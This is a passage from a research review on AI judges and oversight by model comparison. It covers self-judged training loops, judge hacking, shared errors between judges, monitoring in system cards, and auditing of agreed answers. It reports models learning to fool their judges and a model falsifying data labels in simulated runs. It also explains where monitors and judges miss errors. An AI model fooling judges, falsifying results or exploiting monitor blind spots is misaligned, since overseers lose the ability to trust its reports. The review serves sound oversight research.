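Gondara and colleagues extended their comparison of scoring formats by training models on the selected answers, and found that large differences between selections can nearly disappear after training. They used DeepSeek's scores to pick the best answer to each prompt, kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of these, and trained Qwen3-4B on them. For comparison, they also trained it on random, longest-answer and unfiltered data. They ran each condition three times, which produced 66 models. Four other judges compared the models' answers to 300 new prompts with a strong existing answer to the same prompt.

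At the 50% level, data chosen with 1–5 scores, 0–100 scores or comparisons with a fixed answer beat random data by 0.04 to 0.11 in win rate under all four judges. Adjusting for length and formatting changed these differences by less than 0.02.

The formats chose largely different examples. The overlap between two formats' selections (shared examples divided by all examples in either set) averaged 0.02 at the 10% level and 0.15 at the 50% level, compared with about 0.01 and 0.07 for two random selections. Yet no format produced better models than another under more than one of the four judges.

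The format could still matter, because the smallest difference the experiment could detect with 80% power was about 0.03 to 0.05 in win rate, or three to five extra wins per hundred prompts. Models trained on accept-or-reject selections did slightly worse than those trained on 1–5 scores in all 12 combinations of judge and selection level, but these combinations aren't independent, because all four judges assessed the same models.

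The tournament format is the most informative case because its schedule let position bias decide many of the winners, yet its data still beat random data under three of the four judges at the 50% level. A likely reason is that the trained model isn't shown where an answer stood in the judge's prompt, so it can't learn the position bias, which only makes the data noisier. A bias towards long answers would be visible in every example, so the model could learn it.

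### Models that judge their own training answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested several rounds of training in which the model judged its own answers. The task was a logic puzzle about a group of people, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. In each round, Gemma 3 4B wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution several times. It was then trained on pairs in which it had mostly accepted one solution and mostly rejected the other. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

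They tried four thresholds for "mostly" in each round and built the next round on the best result. The last column shows what happened when an answer key replaced the model's verdicts in that round only:

| Round | Best threshold | Average of four thresholds | Answer key in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 40.7% | 39.6% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 42.2% | 53.2% |
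| 3 | 44.1% | 42.4% | 52.6% |

The model's own verdicts clearly helped in the first round, but the gains had almost stopped by the third. The best-threshold column makes progress look steadier than it was because it shows the highest of four noisy results for each round. In the third round, three of the four thresholds gave lower accuracy than the best second-round model.

The early self-judged rounds did no obvious lasting harm, since one round with the answer key then added about 10 points. But the model's own verdicts couldn't replace the key. Qi and colleagues found that self-judged training made the model more likely to solve a puzzle on a single attempt but hardly changed the share of puzzles it could solve at least once in 32 attempts. That suggests the model was learning to favour solutions it could already find.

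Training a model on its own verdicts can also raise the share of answers it accepts without improving its accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K school maths problems, in a format that suppressed its reasoning. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. In a longer test on 128 problems, acceptance stayed near 90% for five rounds and accuracy remained roughly flat.

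Other models also accepted many of the new mistakes. A panel of models from three families, which accepted an answer only if all three approved, let through 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after, in the most favourable of three runs. Training directly against the panel raised this to 73%.

Zhou's set-up left little accuracy to gain, which may explain much of the contrast with Qi and colleagues' results. Even directly rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points. It did not increase the judge's overstatement, so the judge's reward caused that increase. When the judge was asked to write its own answer before using the candidate's, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to 1%. This works when the judge can solve the problem itself, which this judge could do about 93% of the time.

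A better judge reduces the danger that a model will learn to fool it during training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested 12 pairings of a judge with a model in training and found that judges better at telling right from wrong answers were fooled less deeply. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge that reported well-calibrated probabilities stayed slightly cautious, with an average reward that never exceeded the model's true accuracy during all 100 steps of training.

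### Retraining the judge

A judge that learns from its own verdicts usually becomes more confident in its existing preferences. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the judge on pairs in which one answer should be better because of how a model produced it. One model learns to write hard tasks and another learns to solve them. The judge then learns to prefer the solver's answer to the task-writer's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks to one written in a single attempt.

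With Qwen3-4B-Base, average scores on both checkable and open-ended tasks rose through all ten rounds. With a fixed judge, the scores levelled off after about three rounds. The final difference was 1.7 points on checkable tasks and 4.4 on open-ended ones.

The assumed order of the answers was often wrong at first. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the answer built from subtasks only 21% of the time in the first round, but 70–80% of the time later. It preferred the solver's answer to the task-writer's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. The judge therefore had at least one fairly reliable source of labels throughout. It also had outside information from the start, because it began as a reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data.

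### Repeated selection with a small test set

A system can improve without changes to the model by rewriting its instructions and keeping each rewrite that scores better. Hu and Tang studied this with Qwen models in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). In each generation, a model proposed four new versions of its instructions. The loop scored them on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang separately measured accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used.

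In a study with a pre-registered plan, loops that used 16 items to select among versions ended with a selection score 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A fixed rule, rather than a judge model, compared each output with the known answer, so the experiment isolates selection noise, meaning that a version could win by doing unusually well on the particular items in the set.

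Because the loop reused the same 16 items in every generation, instructions that happened to suit those items would score well each time. On a set of banking queries, the small model's selection score rose by 12.5 points while its held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started. Held-out gains grew with the size of the selection set on a question-classification task but not on GSM8K.

Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but none reliably improved the final result. Their remedy is to score the first and latest versions on 64 items that are never used for selection. With this check, the gain is no longer overstated on average, though a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points. If a model judge had scored the outputs, a larger selection set would have reduced the noise but not the judge's persistent errors. The separate items would need labels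 from another source to reveal those errors.

### When judge error fades and when it builds up

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which errors pass from a judge to the model it trains. In 814 training runs, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A judge's mistakes about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On the training questions, judges rewarded wrong answers from the models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

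When a judge is wrong about a whole kind of question, its mistakes spread to questions outside the training set. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions about former capitals that it had previously got right. When the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it hadn't forgotten most of them.

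To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, using a more lenient grader. Refusals of questions about former capitals rose from 5% with all 12 accepted to 90% with all 12 rejected. A majority vote of five equally strict judges didn't help, because they were unsure about the same answers. The problem wasn't visible in overall accuracy and refusal rates, so a developer would have to count refusals separately for each kind of question.

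Replacing the judge with the model's own majority answers, fixed before training began, worked almost as well as using an answer key, within 0.2 points on average. When the majority answers are recalculated as the model changes, errors can reinforce themselves. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a run in which the accuracy of such a reward fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. The two cases also differ in other ways, including the length of training.

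These experiments used fairly small models, and Yue and Vance's covered only short factual answers. They still support the view that the effect of a judge's errors depends on whether the generator can learn them. Training dilutes errors that follow no pattern the generator can recognise in a prompt or reproduce in an answer, such as those from random tie-breaks, position bias and isolated wrong verdicts. Errors that do follow such a pattern, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user, accumulate when each round of training builds on the last without labels from a source that doesn't share them.

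## What this means for oversight by AI comparison

People have usually provided the outside correction for a judge's errors. But models now produce far more than people can read, so developers often use other models to compare outputs, grade them and watch for misbehaviour. The risk depends on how many errors all the judges miss, and on whether anyone would notice those errors.

### Where models already do the judging

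An AI judge's preferences can serve as the reward in training, a practice called AI feedback. Models also grade tests before a release and monitor behaviour after it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes several such uses. Before the release, the company took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's records and had both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final step of each. A monitoring model rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts at level 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's. Another model simulated the responses of the tools Astra tried to use. To check how realistic the results were, the company showed Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

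Since the release, a model has monitored all of Astra's work that involves tools. Inside the company, a similar monitor alerts people, who can stop the work. In the coding tool Codex, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks any it classifies as unsafe.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them relies partly on an automated audit of behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of an earlier version, explains that one model puts the model under test into difficult situations and another scores its behaviour on about 30 dimensions. Each audit has 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 human-written scenarios. By this measure, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also hires crowd workers to choose between outputs and to test safety.

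Debate is a proposed method for overseeing models that know more than their judges. Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks a side, in the hope that each model will expose the other's mistakes. In many experiments the judge is also a model. Gorbett and colleagues point out that debate and model grading both depend on the check remaining informative when the model being checked is wrong.

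### The argument for worry

The concern about these practices rests on three premises:

- People check only the outputs that judges pass on to them or disagree about.
- Selection favours outputs that the judge overrates.
- Judges share errors with each other and with the models they judge.

If all three hold, agreement between judges can hide the errors that matter.

A developer chooses what people check and can change that choice at any time. In practice, people often rely heavily on the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation systems either treat a judge's outputs as the truth or apply rough corrections. If people had read only the level-3 flags in the coding simulation, they would have seen about one Astra task in 1,600.

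Unread outputs can distort even a comparison between two models. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 50% of Astra's. The true totals would be about 91 cases for Sol and 68 for Astra, a fall of 25%, compared with a 53% fall in flagged cases. People would have to read tasks that the monitor didn't flag to learn the real detection rates.

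The premise about selection has the strongest support, from the winner's curse and from many best-of-n experiments. But most of those experiments used small judge models, so any estimate of the effect's size with the strongest current models is an extrapolation.

Researchers have also measured shared error repeatedly, mostly on questions with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. This share depends on how many of the claims given to the models are false. If two models jointly accept 80% of true claims and 13% of false ones, 14% of the claims they both accept are false when half the claims they are given are false, but less than 2% are when only a tenth are false. Agreement between judges is therefore much more trustworthy when the generator is usually right, even if the judges are no better.

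The argument has been tested least on "the errors that matter". The measurements come from exam questions, language puzzles, product descriptions and ordinary chat, where most mistakes do little harm. They don't establish that judges also share errors about severe failures, such as a dangerous flaw in a program. There is also little evidence on how often several of the strongest judges all pass a wrong answer that has already been chosen over many others. Agreement between judges can hide errors, but these studies don't show how many serious ones it hides in current systems.

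### Replies to the argument

Comparing answers may be easier than producing them. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "generator-verifier gap". It also proves that even a poor judge can rank models correctly without human labels, provided it marks answers only as right or wrong and has the same error rates for every model.

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. It will accept 58% of the answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, and 57% from a model that is right 70% of the time. With enough questions, it ranks the better model first. But if the judge shares errors with the weaker model and accepts 55% of that model's wrong answers, the weaker model's score rises to 58.5% and it ranks first instead. The proof therefore doesn't cover judges that favour models similar to themselves. It also fails when the judge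 uses three or more grades, because the judge could be confusing the higher grades, and we couldn't tell from the scores alone.

Weaker judges have improved stronger models' results, as in Guan and Du's tournaments. Goel and colleagues studied a related effect in training, where a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. Across 12 pairs of models, the strong model gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. This supports AI oversight, but the benefit could shrink if models' mistakes keep becoming more alike.

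A program can check the answers to some tasks exactly, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution. This avoids errors that models share, but a check covers only what its author thought to include, as Stroebl and colleagues' unit tests showed. Vossler and colleagues note that free-text answers, from medical diagnoses to mathematical proofs, are much harder to check automatically.

Developers can also correct for known biases, but they need outside information to do it properly. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, can reward length because a longer answer has more chances to meet the marking criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. GPT-5.5 beat Astra 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment, but Astra led 58.3 to 56.5 after it. Which model is better depends on whether the extra text in GPT-5.5's answers was useful.

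In their study of when debiasing works, Xu and colleagues found that correcting for length helped a judge on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality, but made its choices less accurate on a set of summaries where people gave longer summaries higher scores. A developer can't tell from the judge's verdicts which situation applies.

More accurate judges make fewer errors, so they have fewer to share. Improving accuracy reduced false agreement much more reliably than choosing judges from different families. Checking is still necessary because even a low rate of shared error produces many failures at a large enough scale. A developer also has to know that the judge is accurate on the outputs in question.

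Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* warns against treating human preferences as a gold standard, because people are also swayed by things like order and framing. Human reviewers are still a useful check if they notice some of the errors that the models miss.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Measuring a model's accuracy requires trusted labels, and a judge can reduce the number needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out by how much.

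In their set-up, a developer wants to know how often one model's outputs are correct. The developer has true labels for a few outputs, chosen at random, and the judge's verdicts on those and many more. The judge's average verdict may be too high or too low, so the developer uses the labelled outputs to correct it:

estimate = average verdict on the unlabelled outputs + average of (true label − verdict) on the labelled ones

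If the judge accepts 85% of the unlabelled outputs, and accepts 5 percentage points more of the labelled outputs than are really correct, the estimate is 80%. When the judge is poor, this correction can be noisier than using the labels alone, so the best method gives the judge less weight. Even with unlimited verdicts, the labels are then worth at most this many times their number:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

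Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better without further assumptions about the judge. They also prove that if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels the developer needs.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model and its judge are each right 90% of the time. The most informative judge with that accuracy rejects all the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and an equal number of correct ones. Every answer it accepts is correct, as are half of those it rejects. The variance of the true labels is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once the verdicts are known, only the rejected 20% are uncertain. Each has a variance of 0.25, so the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing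 0.09 by 0.05 gives 1.8, so 1,000 labels plus the judge are worth at most 1,800 labels without it. As the accuracy of both model and judge approaches 100%, the ratio approaches 2.

Another judge could reach the same 90% accuracy by accepting every answer, but its verdicts would carry no information about which answers are wrong. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed.

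Ranking models by the judge's verdicts without any labels can even reverse their order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Two better models get all of those right and some of the others too, for totals of 85% and 90%. The judge marks their additional correct answers wrong and their errors right, because the errors match its own answers. It therefore scores the 85% model at 95% and the 90% model at 90%.

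Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on MT-Bench conversations. With right-or-wrong verdicts, adding a judge more than doubled the effective number of labels only when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, and Llama 3.1 405B then also slightly more than doubled the effective number when it judged Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate.

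The result assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. When judging is much easier, the savings can be larger. For a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, but a developer needs some evidence about those rates.

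The limit applies to measuring a model, so it doesn't prevent a weak judge from choosing good answers. But to measure the selected answers' accuracy, a developer who relies on that judge may still need at least half as many trusted labels as they would without it.

### Acting on the judge's confidence

Another way to save human effort is to use a judge's verdict only when its confidence is high. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap judge and passes low-confidence comparisons to stronger ones. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. The method doesn't send those cases to people, but a developer could.

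One method measures the judge's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with different examples of people's preferences, and averaging the probabilities. It then uses a few hundred comparisons with human labels to set a confidence threshold for accepting verdicts. The threshold starts very strict and is lowered for as long as there is statistical confidence that the accepted verdicts will match people's choices at the target rate.

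With a target of 85% agreement on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the system gave a verdict on 63.2% of pairs. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs, each with a different random split of the data. A simpler rule, without calibration, accepted GPT-4's verdict whenever the model's confidence was at least 85%. That rule gave a verdict on 95.2% of pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of runs.

The system still accepts errors that the judge makes with confidence. In the Chatbot Arena test, the accepted verdicts agreed with people 85.8% of the time. At the rates in that test, the system would decide about 6,320 of 10,000 pairs and contradict people on roughly 900 of them. People reviewing the other 3,680 pairs would see none of those 900. Some of the 900 are matters of taste, but others may be plain mistakes. A stricter target would reduce the number of these disagreements but leave more pairs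 for people to review.

The judge also tends to give no verdict on pairs where people disagree more. On these pairs, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on other pairs. This is sensible, but human reviewers who were sent the pairs without a verdict would spend much of their time on close calls, while clear mistakes in other pairs went unreviewed.

The guarantee covers the average over all accepted verdicts. The system can still meet its target if the judge is always wrong about one kind of question that makes up 2% of accepted cases. The guarantee also depends on the labelled comparisons resembling the ones the system will face. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on some models' outputs and then judging others', and the method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. The test didn't include choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates,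 which would favour answers the judge overrates. A developer who uses the method for selection should calibrate it on selected answers.

### Auditing the answers that judges agree on

Suppose two judges each mark 10,000 answers selected by a system as right or wrong. They both approve 9,500 and disagree about the other 500. Unknown to the developer, 285 (3%) of the answers they both approved are wrong.

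If people review only the 500 disputed answers, they will find none of the 285 errors on which the judges agree. The review is still worthwhile, because one of the judges must be wrong about each disputed answer. If half of those answers are wrong, reviewing them removes 250 errors. But the review doesn't check the other answers, and a developer who treats agreement as proof of correctness will conclude that no errors remain.

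If people instead check 300 of the agreed answers, chosen at random, they will find about nine errors. Correcting nine of the 285 errors hardly improves the output, but the checks show how common errors are. The estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 5.6%, or roughly 130 to 530 errors among the 9,500 agreed answers. The nine errors may also have something in common, such as the same misread instruction, which would help the developer find others.

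When a random check finds no errors, a simple rule gives an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent checks find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

upper limit with 95% confidence = 3 / n

After 300 checks without an error, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. That still allows up to 94 errors among the 9,500 agreed answers. This limit assumes that the reviewers notice every error they see. If they miss 30% of them, it rises to about 1.4%. Reviewers should assess each answer before they see the judges' verdicts, since knowing that two models approved it could make them less careful.

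Small random checks often miss rare failures. OpenAI reports a test in which the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have a 60% chance of finding no falsified labels. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, 300 checks would miss it 97% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks without an error, three times the number of answers in this batch.

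To catch severe failures, it therefore makes sense to check more of the answers where a mistake would do the most harm. If 200 of the 9,500 agreed answers involve deleting data or changing security settings, people can read all 200. A model can also rank the agreed answers by how likely they are to be wrong. The classifier that Gorbett and colleagues trained to find false agreements ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets. Chance would be 50%. Such a search can find additional errors, but the developer still needs the random sample to estimate how many it missed.
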